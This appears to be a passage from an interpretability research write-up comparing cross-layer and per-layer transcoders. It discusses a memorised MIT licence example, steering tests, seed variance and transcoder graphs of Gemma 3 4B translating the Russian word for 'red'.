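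If the PLT account is right, the CLT has left out a step that the network also uses on unfamiliar text. The researchers argue that a CLT could reasonably merge the verb features into a licence feature only if the verb features were specific to that licence, and the tests show that they are not. The difference matters for predicting what the network will do with a licence it has never seen, because general grammar should carry over to the new text but a lookup of the MIT licence should not.

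### Grammar or lookup?

The true circuit is unknown, and the researchers accept that the network might use a lookup here and that the PLTs might be adding the intermediate structure. PLTs can be wrong about repeated text. In Olah's toy model, one memorised an input that the network handled with a general mechanism. If the PLTs are wrong about the licence, the error is the opposite one, because they have replaced a memorised lookup with intermediate structure.

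Steering the verb features changes the real network's output in the way their description predicts, so they are unlikely to be pure invention. But this doesn't show that they help produce "sell" in the memorised passage. If −0.7 multiplies the features' normal activations, the intervention reverses them instead of removing them, which could change the output even if the original prediction didn't depend on them. Setting the features to zero would be a better test. If "sell" became less likely and "selling" more likely, the prediction would depend on the features. If nothing changed, the prediction could come from a lookup or from other features that do the same job.

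One objection is that the CLT simply missed a feature in this case. The researchers reply that the training loss encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle of a computation. But a single missing feature isn't enough to tell whether the cause was this bias or chance. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different seeds at the same site can share fewer than half of their features, so a second CLT might contain the verb features and a second set of PLTs might lack them. The search for a counterpart also covered only the CLT's circuits for this prompt. Running the 20 verb lists through the CLT and checking all of its features would show whether it lacks such a feature or has one that contributes little to the licence.

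The researchers noticed that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which they expected to be the easiest, and they can't yet explain why. The licence is therefore an awkward test case. If the CLT reconstructs the passage badly, error nodes could carry some of the influence that is attributed to grammar in the PLT graph, and the visible part of the CLT graph would look more like a lookup than the full computation does. The replacement scores of the two graphs would help determine whether this happened.

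The cause of the bias is also uncertain. In the informal trial on Qwen 3, penalising each layer's decoder separately made little difference to the spread of active features, though the tanh may have cancelled most of the change. The separate penalties also widened the range of activation sizes, which made the tanh harder to calibrate.

The researchers also found CLT features harder to steer than they had expected, which they see as consistent with unfaithful circuits. Ameisen and colleagues describe a problem that would arise even with a faithful CLT. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the network's layer 2 output helps cause its layer 3 output. Adding the feature's vector at both layers then counts part of its effect twice. To avoid this, they calculate the changed MLP outputs once and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer. The result depends on the layer chosen, and they typically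 try several and keep the one with the largest effect. A PLT feature doesn't have this problem because it writes at only one layer, and comparisons of steering results should allow for that difference.

A behavioural test could supplement the graphs. If someone rewrote the list as "publishing, distributing, sublicensing, and/or", a network that uses general grammar should predict "selling", while one that depends only on the exact text should become uncertain or still predict "sell". Even if it predicts "selling", the network might use grammar for the altered list and a lookup for the original. A researcher could check this by copying the verb features' activations from the altered run into the original one and seeing whether "sell" becomes "selling".

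### Two per-layer transcoders can disagree as well

Two transcoders of the same type may also give different accounts of one prediction, so disagreement between a CLT and a PLT isn't necessarily due to the cross-layer design. In an example from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" into English. Three neurons at layer 22 are active on the Russian word, and each responds to more than red. The first responds to "red" and "transparent", the second to various colours and the word "color", and the third to words that sound alike, such as "ted", "teddy" and "red".

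In the pruned graph from Gemma Scope's transcoder, the only features at this layer are closely related to these neurons, although some respond more specifically to "red" than the neurons do. In the graph from the researchers' own TopK transcoder, several features' strongest examples are all of the word "red". One of these features corresponds to the third neuron, and two others mix several neurons. For example, the decoder direction of one of the two has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the first neuron's output direction and 0.85 with a weighted combination of four neurons.

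In the first graph, the network represents red through a few neurons with mixed meanings, while the second graph contains dedicated features for red. The transcoders differ in sparsity method and training, and the TopK one was attached at a different point from the researchers' other transcoders, so the attachment site may have contributed to the difference between the graphs. The researchers see the example as early evidence that transcoders can separate the meanings of a neuron, but they are unsure whether the network itself represents such features.

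The same work compares PLT graphs with graphs built directly from neurons on 30 prompts. With between 10 and 100 active units, Gemma Scope's transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. Keeping every neuron gives a score of 1 because the error nodes then contribute nothing, but the resulting graph is no easier to read than the network. In the last third of the layers, features that follow single neurons made up about 38% of the graph nodes for one transcoder and at least 40% for the others. PLT and neuron graphs therefore share many of their late nodes. They share fewer in the early layers, where neuron-like features made up at most a third of the nodes and pruning reduced that fraction further.
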